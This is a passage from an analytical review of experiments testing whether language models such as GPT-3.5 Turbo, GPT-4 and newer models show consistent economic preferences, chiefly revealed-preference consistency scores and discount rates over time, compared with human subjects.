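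Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95 percent of the simulated subjects, and two of those beat 99 percent. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed the 95 percent threshold by chance. This is some evidence that a few models' answers have structure, but most models' choices were indistinguishable from random ones. The seven included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but also the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, so size doesn't explain which models passed.

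A model that always picked the most noncommittal combination on the list would look consistent without weighing the moral questions, just as a simple habit could produce a good score on the budgets over money. The seven models that passed had estimated ideal ratings between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the neutral midpoint of 2.5.

### Time, food and inverted prices remain untested

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the time or food budgets, or of the inverted price wording in any domain, on a model newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Andrews reviewed the evidence on GARP and language models in August 2026 and cited only the 2023 study for time and food.

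The closest recent work is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), which tested three current mid-sized models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, on 15 choice tasks. The tasks include budget lines over money for oneself and others and over environmental benefits, but none involves trading a sooner payment for a later one. The paper uses the answers to estimate how much weight each model puts on its own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. Its method attributes some choices to random error, so it can estimate these weights even for a model whose choices violate GARP.

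The lack of a test with inverted prices is the more serious gap. All the prompts in the 2025 study stated prices as dollars per point, so its high scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cover only the wording that GPT-3.5 Turbo also handled well. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly divided 1 by 1.25 in its practice question and still favored the date with the lower return, so a later model's ability to solve research problems does not guarantee that it would handle inverted prices well.

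A rerun on the scale of the 2023 experiment would be cheap. It would need at least one condition with all 25 questions in a single message for its results to be comparable. A second condition with one question per message would show how much of any drop in scores was due to the prices and how much to keeping track of the answers.

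## Comparison with people given the same kind of budgets

In July 2023, Chen and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with a representative sample of 347 Americans recruited on Prolific. Each person made 25 allocations in all four domains under one of the three formats. The observation counts in the published regressions imply that 115 people saw the standard wording, 111 the inverted wording and 121 the lists. The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo's baseline scores therefore uses about a third of the sample.

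Everyone who finished received 6 dollars. The researchers also paid one person in 30 a bonus based on one of that person's 100 decisions, chosen at random. If the decision was about time, they paid the amount for today after approving the submission and the rest 30 days later. The food choices were hypothetical, and a winner whose food decision was drawn got a flat 50 dollars.

| Domain | People's mean CCEI | GPT's mean CCEI | People who satisfied GARP, out of 115 | GPT runs that satisfied GARP, out of 100 |
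|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 91 (79%) | 89 |
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 70 (61%) | 95 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 60 (52%) | 81 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 50 (43%) | 92 |

Chen and colleagues don't state people's pass rates directly, but the rates can be calculated from their predictive-success figures. For time, people's predictive success was 0.790. Adding back the share of random choosers who passed, 0.001, gives a pass rate of 79.1 percent, or 91 of 115 people. The figures for the other domains also correspond to whole numbers of people, which supports the estimate of 115.

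GPT's mean CCEI was significantly higher than people's in every domain, but the gap was only 0.012 for time, compared with 0.036 for food. The gap in pass rates was 10 percentage points for time and 49 for food. The 10-point gap is about two standard errors, so it is barely distinguishable from chance.

Most people also had perfect scores on the time task, which no model can beat. If we pair a random person with a random GPT run on that task, both have a perfect score of 1 in about 70 percent of pairs. Only the run does in about 19 percent, and only the person does in about 9 percent. On the food task, only the run has a perfect score in more than half of the pairs.

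### Why the gap is smallest for time

People mostly put all their points on whichever date returned more. Their pooled curvature for time was 0.981, where 1 would mean always choosing the date that returned more. With equal weights on the two dates, someone with that curvature would put about 99 of the 100 points on a date that returned 10 percent more per point. Always choosing the higher return only requires seeing which of two numbers is larger, and anyone who does so without error satisfies GARP.

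In the other three domains, people's curvature was 0.335 for risk, 0.330 for social choices and 0.386 for food, so a typical person divided the points and had to judge a new division in every round. Someone who estimates the division will sometimes give slightly too much to the more expensive good, and one small misjudgment can violate GARP.

If this is right, many people should have fallen just short of perfect consistency for food, and few for time. The sample sizes in another of the published regressions suggest that they did. Across all three formats, 283 of the 347 people had a CCEI above 0.95 for time and the same number did for food, even though people were much more likely to be perfectly consistent about time.

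The time task also shows that a consistency score is a poor measure of the quality of the choices. At the practice returns of 0.8 dollars today and 0.2 next month, the typical person would have put everything on today and received 80 dollars. GPT's estimated preferences imply a split worth about 67 dollars in total. People were slightly less consistent than GPT, but the rule most of them followed yields more money.

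Chen and colleagues also conclude that GPT responded more to prices than people did, because the rank correlation between relative prices and relative quantities in the time decisions was −0.966 for GPT and −0.788 for people. But that statistic measures how orderly the responses were, not their size. A person who moves the whole budget for a 10 percent difference in returns responds far more strongly than GPT did. The researchers also had to replace the zeros in corner allocations with a small constant, so the order of people's corner choices partly depends on that adjustment.

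### Was GPT more patient than people?

Chen and colleagues describe GPT as more patient than people because its pooled weight on today was 0.504, compared with 0.513 for people. Taken at face value, these weights mean that a dollar next month is worth about 98 cents today to GPT and 95 cents to people.

However, the standard error on people's weight was 2.849, although the weight can only lie between 0 and 1. A number picked at random from that range would have a standard deviation of only 0.29. The pooled estimate therefore gives no information about people's patience, and the researchers' test showed no significant difference between people and GPT.

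Such a large error probably reflects a problem with the calculation. The researchers estimated $g$ from the budget shares and then converted it into the weight on today. When $\rho$ is close to 1, small changes in the weight correspond to huge changes in $g$. At $\rho = 0.981$, $g$ is 1 if the weight is 0.5, about 15 if it is 0.513 and about 200 if it is 0.525. Most rounds also offered returns too unequal to reveal how patient people with $\rho$ this close to 1 were.

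The estimates for individuals provide better evidence. People's weights on today averaged 0.547, with a standard deviation of 0.103, and the difference from GPT's average of 0.504 was statistically significant. But a weight of 0.547 makes a dollar next month worth only 83 cents today, which compounds to a discount rate of more than 800 percent a year. The typical participant was probably not that impatient.

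A few very impatient people could have produced this average. If 92 percent of participants had a weight of 0.516 and the other 8 percent had a weight of 0.9, the mean would be 0.547 and the standard deviation 0.104, almost exactly as reported. The median would show whether this happened, but the published tables give only means and standard deviations.

The payment arrangements could also have affected people's weights. A participant who put everything on today did not have to trust an unfamiliar research team to pay a month later. But the opening instructions warned that bonuses could take up to a week to arrive, and people learned only at the end that the researchers would pay the amount for today immediately. Some of them may have taken "today" to mean "within a week", which would weaken any special attraction of immediate money.

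### Budgets over time with real payments

Three other experiments used convex time budgets with people and paid every participant for one randomly chosen decision. In the table, a $\beta$ below 1 means present bias.

| Study | Participants | Delay between payments | Sooner date | Largest payments | Corner allocations | Present-bias factor $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Sprenger | 97 American students | 5, 10 or 14 weeks | Today, or in 1 or 5 weeks | 20 to 25 dollars | About 70% | 1.004 |
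| Balakrishnan and colleagues | 494 adults in Nairobi | 2 to 4 weeks | Today, or in 2 or 4 weeks | 2,400 shillings (about 24 dollars) | About 40% | 0.90–0.92 if paid at once, 0.98–0.99 if paid by evening |
| Cheung and colleagues | 697 Chinese high-school students | 3 weeks | In 1 week, then today | Roughly 35 yuan or 70 pieces of food | Not offered | 0.66 for money, 0.70 and 0.72 for food |

In their main specification, Andreoni and Sprenger estimated a discount rate of 30 percent a year and a curvature of 0.920. With the type of model Chen and colleagues used, which allows for corner allocations and assumes almost no other income, the curvature was 0.977, very close to the 0.981 for the American sample in 2023. More than a third of the students chose a corner in all 45 decisions.

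Because these budget lines never crossed, the closest substitute for a GARP score is whether the students put fewer tokens on the sooner date as the interest for waiting rose. In the set of questions for which the researchers report this, only 8 of the 97 students ever put more tokens on the sooner date when the interest rose.

In *How soon is now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) tested whether that study found no present bias because its "immediate" payments reached students' mailboxes hours after they made their choices. They ran their experiment in Nairobi and sent every payment by mobile money. In one version, same-day payments arrived as people left the session, and in the other they arrived by six in the evening. People discounted all later payments by an extra 8 to 10 percent when same-day payments were immediate, and by an extra 2 percent or less when they came in the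 evening.

This experiment also included some crossing budget lines. Over 24 decisions, 61.3 percent of participants satisfied GARP, compared with 13.1 percent of simulated random choosers, a difference (predictive success) of 0.48. The American sample's predictive success for time was much higher, at 0.79, but the two sets of budgets were different. Nairobi participants divided their money between the two dates in about 60 percent of decisions, so they had more chances to be slightly inconsistent than people who mostly put all their money on one date.

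Among people in Nairobi whose savings were larger than the biggest sooner payment, only 14 percent always took the whole later payment when waiting a few weeks would at least double their money. People might have split their budgets because they urgently needed money on both dates, but this result shows that a wish to spread payments out can be strong even in people who could have drawn on their savings instead.

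*Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2022) is the best comparison when the reward is food. Students in Guiyang chose among six ways to split each reward between a sooner and a later date. The rewards were money, a healthy snack such as raisins or almonds, and an unhealthy snack such as Skittles or potato chips. The students chose a week before the sooner date and again on that date. In the second session, the median student moved about 4 percentage points of the money and about 2 points of the food to the sooner date.

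The size of the present bias in this study depends on the statistical method. The estimates in the table come from a model of choice among the six options. A method closer to Andreoni and Sprenger's gave estimates of 0.85 for money and 0.88 to 0.89 for food, which still indicate present bias, but a much milder one. Choices were highly consistent, with an average CCEI of 0.98 for all three rewards. Students averaged fewer than two GARP violations per reward in each session, compared with 12 for a random chooser.

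All three studies varied the sooner date, so they could detect present bias. The Guiyang experiment could also show whether students kept to their earlier choices. The GPT experiment used only one pair of dates in one session, so it has no comparable results.

We can still compare the total discount on a payment about a month away. By the main estimates, a dollar in 30 days was worth about 98 cents today to both Andreoni and Sprenger's students and GPT. It was worth about 72 cents to the Nairobi participants who received immediate payments. GPT therefore looks more patient than some groups of people but not others.

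GPT's tendency to put some money on each date is also within the range of human behavior. Its curvature of 0.466 was far from the nearly linear 0.98 of the two American groups, but the Nairobi estimate that assumes no other income was about 0.4 when converted to the same scale. The GPT and Nairobi figures are only roughly comparable because the statistical methods differ.

### Incentives and attention

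The researchers could not pay GPT, and the people in the parallel experiment had only slightly more at stake. Each decision had a 1 in 3,000 chance of determining a bonus. In the practice question, putting everything on today and putting everything on next month differ by 60 dollars, so choosing the better date would have raised a participant's expected earnings by 2 cents.

The median participant spent 30.5 minutes on the whole experiment, including the instructions and comprehension questions. That leaves an average of at most about 18 seconds for each of the 100 decisions. Some human inconsistency was probably due to haste or boredom. A person who took more care might have matched GPT, but the experiment didn't test this.

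The lack of real stakes might also explain why people scored lowest on food. In Guiyang, where the researchers handed out the food, students were as consistent about snacks as about money. But those students chose from six listed options, and the quantities were much more realistic than those in the other study, which went up to 100 kilograms of meat. The two studies make the explanation plausible but don't isolate the effect of real stakes.

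Some poor answers are also missing from both the GPT and human data. The researchers dropped GPT's refusals and warned people that mistakes on the comprehension questions could end their participation. The human averages therefore come from people who understood the task well enough to continue.

### A varied group of people and one model

People's preferences differed much more than GPT's runs did:

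| Estimated parameter | Standard deviation across people | Standard deviation across GPT runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on today | 0.103 | 0.020 |
| Curvature for time | 0.295 | 0.072 |
| Weight on one's own money | 0.203 | 0.019 |
| Weight on meat | 0.236 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out anyone with a CCEI below 0.95, so they mostly reflect differences between fairly consistent people. The weight on meat varied almost 50 times as much across people as across GPT runs, which is unsurprising since some people love meat and others avoid it.

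All the runs came from one model, so the significance tests show only that GPT-3.5 Turbo, under these instructions, scored higher on average than this sample of Americans.

The GPT runs also could not replace a human sample in a study of patience, because their average can match people's while almost all the variation is missing. For example, among people with high consistency scores, participants who were not white put 0.064 more weight on today than white participants did, but telling GPT to act as people of different ethnicities did not change the weight it put on today.

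### How reliable people's scores are

Economists sometimes treat the CCEI as a measure of a person's general ability to make good decisions. If they are right, people who score well on one task should also score well on others.

The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the GPT experiment, measured how consistently 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China chose in two settings. One score came from 22 budget decisions about risky assets, and the other from two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The two scores were uncorrelated, and three other measures of consistency gave the same result.

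Scores within one setting were more closely related. Another 302 customers' scores on risk, social and food tasks were moderately correlated. In data from an earlier experiment, the researchers found a rank correlation of 0.51 between people's risk and time scores. But in the supermarket, correlations between scores for different kinds of food and between scores for different periods were generally low.

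The supermarket data could hide a real relationship, because choices there depended on season, time of day and discounts, and a shopper may be buying for a whole family. But the experiments alone cast doubt on a single underlying ability. With a correlation of 0.51, a person's rank on one task accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ranks on the other.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, cite Nitsch and colleagues (2022) as showing that consistency indices such as the CCEI are highly sensitive to how the measurement is designed, and conclude that this makes them less useful as stable descriptions of how someone makes decisions.

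High scores make the problem worse because the index cannot rank people who tie. For time, 79 percent of people scored exactly 1, so a single slip could move someone from a tie for first place into the bottom fifth. People do vary when they face the same question twice. Cheung and colleagues repeated one budget within each session, and 57 percent of students chose exactly the same option both times, while 81 percent chose the same or a neighboring one. Random choices would have given about 17 and 44 percent.

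Random variation of this kind largely averages out over 115 people, so the human averages in the 2023 experiment are more dependable than any one person's score. Averaging doesn't remove the effects of differences in design, however. People and GPT had the same budgets, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but people's consistency fell less than GPT's under the two altered formats, which was enough to reverse their ranking.

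Comparisons with earlier human studies are less reliable because those studies used different budgets, some of them much harder. Chen and colleagues reported that GPT exceeded the average scores from previous research, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.918. Aguiar and Kashaev analyzed one experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three assets. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the mean CCEI was 0.870. Fifty choices form 1,225 pairs that could contradict each other, compared with 300 for GPT's 25 choices. With three assets, a set of choices can also be inconsistent even when no two of them contradict each other. GPT-3.5 Turbo wasn't tested on budgets like these, so we can't conclude from its score of 0.997 that it would have done better on them than those 154 people.

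## Discounting measured by choices between two dated payments

GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly discounted next month's money when it divided a budget. But when Goli and Singh (2023) had it choose between two payments in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, it took the earlier one 78 percent of the time, and raising the interest on the later one from 5 to 200 percent a year made no difference. Andreoni and Sprenger wanted to replace this kind of either/or question with divisible budgets.

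Researchers estimate the discount rate from the point at which the subject switches to the later payment. Suppose someone prefers 100 dollars now to 102 dollars in six months, but would wait for 104. The switching point is near 103, so if utility is linear, the discount rate is about 3 percent over six months, or about 6 percent a year with compounding. If a subject always takes the earlier payment, there is no switching point, and the answers show only that the discount rate is higher than any interest rate offered.

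### 1,000 tokens in a month, or more later

Goli and Singh told the model to act as a survey participant who earns tokens. The sooner payment was always 1,000 tokens in one month, and the later one came 1 to 36 months after that. They set the later amount, which ranged from 1,004 to 27,000 tokens, so that waiting earned 5 to 200 percent a year. Because even the sooner payment was a month away, present bias could not affect the choice.

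The researchers asked each question in a new conversation and put the sooner payment first in half of the conversations. To prevent refusals, they wrote the model's first reply, in which it agreed to take part. They asked every question in 22 languages, 100 times each for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10 times each for GPT-4.

Goli and Singh describe GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences as lexicographic, meaning that it compared the dates first and considered the amounts only if the dates were the same. As a check, they offered it two different amounts on the same date, and it chose the larger one 74 percent of the time. A model that followed a rule of always choosing the earlier payment, but made mistakes as often as that, would choose the later one about 26 percent of the time, which is close to the 22 percent that Goli and Singh observed. Mistakes can't fully explain the result, since the share of later choices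 also varied with the delay and the language.

GPT-4 did respond to interest, so the researchers could estimate a discount rate for it. They assumed that the model usually picks the option with the higher discounted value but sometimes errs. With a delay of $d$ months between the payments, annual interest $i$ and an annual discount rate $\delta$, their model reduces to

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{sooner})}{\Pr(\text{later})} = \frac{d}{12\mu}\,\ln\frac{1+\delta}{1+i},$$

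where a larger $\mu$ means more erratic choices. The estimated $\delta$ is the interest rate at which GPT-4 would choose each payment half the time.

| GPT-4's instructions | Annual discount rate, languages with weak future marking | Annual discount rate, languages with strong future marking |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 172–195% | 195–221% |
| Reason step by step first | 121–137% | 130–147% |

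The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. Without reasoning, GPT-4 took the later payment only 16 percent of the time. Its estimated discount rate was close to the highest interest rate on offer, so the data give little indication of how much more interest it would have needed to choose the later payment. Having it reason before choosing raised the share of later choices to 34.5 percent. When Goli and Singh replaced tokens with dollars in English, the estimated discount rate was 119 percent, compared with 4 to 30 percent in the human studies they cite.

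The table's columns reflect a theory about grammar. A German speaker can say the equivalent of "I go to the cinema tomorrow", while an English speaker generally needs "will" or "going to". Some economists have found that people save more if their language, like German or Mandarin, doesn't require a special form for the future. In such languages, GPT-4's discount rates were lower, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the later payment about 23 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in other languages.

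But this gap is small compared with the differences between individual languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the later payment 37.2 percent of the time in Malay and 6.6 percent in Russian, and the ranking of languages changed considerably with the model and the instructions. Languages also differ in the amount and subject matter of their training text, so the comparison is weak evidence that grammar caused the gap.

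### 100 dollars now, or more later

Newer models have given much more patient answers. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They told each model that it was choosing for a user between 100 dollars right now and a larger sum later, and asked it to explain its choice. The later sum went up to 105 dollars for a delay of one month, 115 for six months, 120 for one year and 250 for five years. They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions.

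For each horizon, a perfectly consistent model would refuse every sum below some cutoff and accept every sum above it. Fish and colleagues looked for the annual interest rate whose cutoffs came closest to the model's choices. They then calculated a reliability score, which is 1 minus the distance between those cutoffs and the choices. They treat a rate as meaningful only if reliability is high, which they define as 0.80 or more. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below that level, at 0.75, though they still list a rate for it.

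Random choice scores above 0 on reliability, as it does on the CCEI. If the distance is an average over the sums on offer, a model that flipped a coin every time would be wrong half the time at every sum and score about 0.5. A score of 0.80 is then only three-fifths of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. A model that took the 100 dollars every time would score 1 without considering the sums. Fish and colleagues guarded against this with a second test, in which they stated the user's interest rate and checked whether the model applied it. All 15 models that took this test were at least 94 percent accurate.

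These are the results for six of the newest models, all at least a year old by December 2026:

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All horizons | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 0.91 |
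| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |

Most of these rates are close to what a person could earn on savings or a safe bond. That is a sensible benchmark for a financial adviser, because a user who needs money sooner can often borrow and one who doesn't can invest. The rates may therefore reflect the return the models treat as normal, and be only weak evidence of how they would weigh waiting itself.

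Gemini 3 Pro Preview had by far the highest rate at one month. It once turned down 105 dollars in a month, arguing that the 5-dollar gain did not justify the wait and the effort of tracking the payment. A flat charge of about 1 dollar for any wait, plus about 11 percent a year, would roughly reproduce its rates for the three shorter horizons. GPT-4o's rate also fell, from 12.7 percent at one month to about 6 percent at the longer horizons. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o's discounting slowed as the delay grew, but a small fixed charge for waiting would produce much the same pattern.

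Fish and colleagues also repeated the test with 36 names for the user. The choice of model explained 97.9 percent of the variation in the rates, and the name had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the rates don't depend on the user's name, but the researchers did not vary the role, the currency or the request for an explanation.

### Small models whose choices don't fit discounting

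A set of choices implies a discount rate only if longer delays make waiting less attractive and larger premiums make it more attractive. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choices by open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters meet these conditions. In a typical question, the model chose between 11 dollars today and 25 dollars in seven days. The delays ran up to 180 days, and in some questions the sooner payment was two or four weeks away.

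They then fitted the probability of choosing the later payment to the delay $d$ and the premium $r$, which is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one:

$$\Pr(\text{later}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0 + b_d d + b_p r)}}.$$

Discounting requires $b_d$ to be negative and $b_p$ to be positive, so that a longer delay requires a larger premium. Most of the models did not show this pattern. For Qwen3-4B, the fit implied that longer delays required less compensation. The larger Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception and showed the expected pattern whether or not it reasoned before answering. Reasoning made models more consistent on separate tests of rational choice, but it did not reliably produce the expected pattern in their choices about time.

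The questions could not have measured discount rates as low as those in *EconEvals*. At 5 percent a year, the later payment is the better choice in nearly every question, so a model with GPT-5's discount rate would almost always choose it. A few mistakes could then determine the slope of the model's fitted curve. The test is better at detecting erratic choices than at distinguishing between patient models.

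Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, estimated discounting for a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning first. They used a standard questionnaire of 27 either/or choices and a formula in which a dollar after $D$ days is worth $1/(1+kD)$ dollars now. People had a $k$ of about 0.013, and the models they tested had values three to eight times lower. At these rates, a dollar in 30 days is worth about 72 cents now to the people and 89 to 95 cents to the models.

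The same researchers changed the model's choices without changing the question. They identified a direction in its activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another) that separates short-term from long-term answers. Adding a multiple of this direction at one layer made the odds of a long-term completion about 3.4 times as high, but larger multiples made the model's writing worse. The 3.4 figure measures a preference between completions and does not translate into a discount rate.

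This version of Qwen3-4B also failed a simpler test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it 20,000 dollars in six months or at least 100,000 dollars in ten years, with a deadline that only the earlier payment could meet. About half the time, it chose the payment that would miss the deadline, and its choice depended mostly on which option was presented first. Of the 30 models that took this test, only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

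### Job offers and late appointments

Two other studies measured attitudes to time without offering two dated payments. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, had models act as an unemployed worker who gets a benefit $b$ and one job offer each day. Accepting an offer means earning that wage every day from then on, while rejecting it means another day on the benefit and a new offer. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage. The lowest acceptable wage $w^*$ satisfies

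$$w^* - b = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,E\big[\max(w - w^*, 0)\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the value of a dollar tomorrow relative to a dollar today. The left side is what the worker gives up by rejecting an offer of $w^*$, and the right side is the discounted gain from a possible better offer.

Suppose the benefit is 100 dollars a day and offers are normally distributed, with an average of 200 dollars and a standard deviation of 50. A worker who accepts anything above 150 dollars has a $\beta$ of about 0.48, and one who accepts only offers above 200 has a $\beta$ of about 0.83. A worker with a $\beta$ of 0.99 would accept only offers above about 271 dollars.

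Cook and colleagues tested mainly open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They estimated $\beta$ only when a model's decisions showed a clear minimum wage that fit the theory. The smallest model's decisions almost never did. The average estimates mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8, and the estimates for a single model under a single wording typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3.

These figures are not plausible as attitudes to waiting. At a daily factor of 0.8, a dollar received in a month would be worth about a tenth of a cent today, while a person who discounts at 20 percent a year has a daily factor of about 0.9995. The job-search prompt also included the instruction to "maximize your lifetime income", which leaves no reason to discount except the stated chance of dying each day. A low $\beta$ therefore suggests that the models underestimated the value of waiting for another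 offer. Rewording the problem as the sale of a financial asset changed the estimates a lot, and the direction varied by model. Mistral Small 3.1's $\beta$ was 0.46 higher in the job-search version than in the asset version, while Phi 4's was 0.38 lower.

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the price of a delay by asking five models whether a user should accept between 1 and 25 dollars for a 60-minute delay to an appointment, changing only the user's country. Averaged over the models and three wordings, the acceptable payment was 12.20 dollars for users in European countries and 7.50 dollars for users in African ones. All five models gave the highest figure for Europe, and four gave the lowest for Africa.

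For two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a country's mean income explained more than 80 percent of the variation between countries. A survey-based index of national patience explained less than 30 percent for every model. The models seem to have treated an hour mainly as lost earnings, which is different from a discount rate because someone can value an hour of their time highly and still be happy to wait a year for a larger payment.

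### Why the estimates disagree

The three main sets of estimates come from experiments that differed in several ways at once:

| | Budget task of Chen and colleagues | Goli and Singh | Fish and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 16 models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Possible answers | Any division of 100 points | One of two payments | One of two payments |
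| Role of the model | Human decision maker | Survey participant | Assistant choosing for a user |
| Sooner date | Today | In one month | Now |
| Reasons before the choice | No | In one version for GPT-4 | The prompt asked for reasons |
| Annual discount rate | About 21%, very imprecise | None for GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 120–220% for GPT-4 | 3.8–11.4% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in both kinds of task, so the contrast between its results mostly reflects the method. Curvature explains only a little of it. With the budget estimates of 0.984 for the monthly discount factor and 0.466 for $\rho$, a subject would give up 1,000 tokens for a larger sum $X$ a month later only if $X$ were at least

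$$X = 1000 \times 0.984^{-1/0.466} \approx 1035.$$

An analyst who assumed linear utility would read that as a rate of about 51 percent a year instead of 21 percent. But a subject with those preferences would still switch to the later payment once the interest passed about 51 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't switch even at 200 percent.

The answer format is a better explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also inconsistent when Chen and colleagues replaced the division of points with a list of dollar amounts. The model may have used a different shortcut in each task. It may have divided points according to their returns, mostly ignoring the dates, and chosen between payments according to their dates, mostly ignoring the amounts. The first shortcut would look like near-perfect patience and the second like extreme impatience, though neither involves weighing money against time.

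The role the prompt gives a model could also affect its choices. An assistant choosing for a user has reason to recommend the better investment, whereas a model acting as a survey participant may imitate an impatient person. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt described a future-oriented decision maker. Identity and location had only a partial effect. None of these studies asked a model the same question both for itself and for a user, so it remains unknown how whose money is at stake affects the choice.

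Models have also been trained on text about these experiments. Cook and colleagues found that many models immediately recognized their job-search prompt as a well-known textbook problem. Choices between a smaller sooner and a larger later payment are at least as familiar. Psychology textbooks describe people taking the earlier reward and finance textbooks explain how to calculate which payment is worth more, so the training text could push a model toward either answer. Asking for reasons might favor the financial calculation, which would fit GPT-4's greater patience when it reasoned first. GPT-4's explanations also mentioned risk and uncertainty more as the delay grew, so some of its apparent impatience may have been doubt that the later payment would arrive.

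Models discount at different rates even when they answer the same questions. In *EconEvals*, the highest rate was three times the lowest. The gap between GPT-4's 119 percent for dollars in English and GPT-4o's 6.7 percent is much larger, but GPT-4o was also given a different role, offered an immediate sooner payment and asked for reasons. The range of sums on offer did not create this gap. A subject with a rate of 119 percent would have taken the 100 dollars in every *EconEvals* question, and GPT-4o often chose to wait. The published results can't separate the effect of the newer model from that of the new instructions.

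## Whether a high score shows a stable preference

GPT-3.5 Turbo looked almost perfectly patient when it divided a budget and extremely impatient when it chose between two dated payments. A near-perfect consistency score therefore cannot be enough to establish a stable attitude to time. The argument from the score to a preference has four steps:

1. The model's choices satisfy GARP.
2. The budgets would have exposed inconsistent choices.
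3. Some well-behaved utility function therefore fits the choices.
4. That function describes a preference, which the model keeps when the wording changes and brings to other tasks.

For the baseline runs, the evidence supports every step except the last. In the time task, 89 of 100 runs satisfied GARP and the rest came close, while 99.9 percent of random choosers violated it. Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits each run that passed. As Andrews points out, GARP covers everything utility maximization implies for a set of budget choices, so no further test of the same 25 answers could overturn that result. Settling any dispute about the last step requires new answers.

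*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) questions whether the theory applies to language models, since it presumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. The budgets are explicit in these prompts, so the remaining doubt is whether the model acts as a single agent. Afriat's theorem doesn't imply that a utility function fitted to one conversation will describe the model's choices in the next. Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role throughout each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

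### The case for reading the score as decision quality

Chen and colleagues follow a tradition of treating consistency as a measure of how well people make decisions. Economists have linked people's scores to their occupation, income and wealth. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than people on the CCEI and on three alternative indices. It also responded more closely to prices, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it was "more capable of making reasonable responses to the changes in prices". They conclude that the model has potential as a general decision-support tool.

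In later results, listing the options didn't lower the scores of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, which strengthens this case in one respect. Wang and colleagues also ran a kind of Turing test, in which they repeatedly drew one score from a model and one from a person and calculated which was more likely to be human. All four of their models passed, while random choosers failed. To pass, a model's score had to be at least as likely to be human as the person's in over half of the comparisons. But many people score exactly 1, so a model can pass just by tying with them.

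Defenders can also point out that the inverted price wording made people less consistent too. If any effect of wording ruled out a stable preference, people wouldn't have stable preferences either. This is a fair objection to an all-or-nothing standard, but GPT-3.5 Turbo does badly on a standard that considers the size of the effect, since its score fell almost six times as much as people's.

A model's consistency score can also stay stable while its preferences change. Wang and colleagues gave their four models several other economic games, including ones about sharing money, contributing to a common fund and taking risks. Replacing open answers with listed options significantly changed all four models' answers in about half the games. The same change had left the two large models' consistency scores intact.

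### Giving up money with a perfect score

A mechanical rule can score 1 and still earn less than it could. GPT-3.5 Turbo's allocations resembled one such rule, a proportional split. In the practice question, that split pays 68 dollars in total (64 today and 4 next month), although 80 dollars is available today.

Chen and colleagues interpret low curvature as a legitimate taste for spreading payments out. But people can spread out their spending without spreading out the payments, because they can save cash. Someone who takes the 80 dollars can spend 64 today and save 16, which leaves 12 dollars more for next month than the split does, even without interest.

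When the returns are reversed, the reply depends on whether the decision maker can borrow, and at what rate. The split then pays 4 dollars today and 64 next month, while putting everything on next month pays 80. A decision maker who chooses the 80 could also have 4 dollars today by borrowing them and repaying the loan out of the extra 16. The split is better only if the loan costs more than 300 percent interest for the month, or if nobody will lend. The prompt included nothing about the decision maker's savings or access to credit.

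This is a good argument against treating the score as a measure of decision quality, at least for payments over time. It doesn't apply to the risk version, where nobody can move money from one outcome to the other. It also doesn't show that the preference is unstable, since a subject could choose the same wasteful split every time and under every wording.

### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

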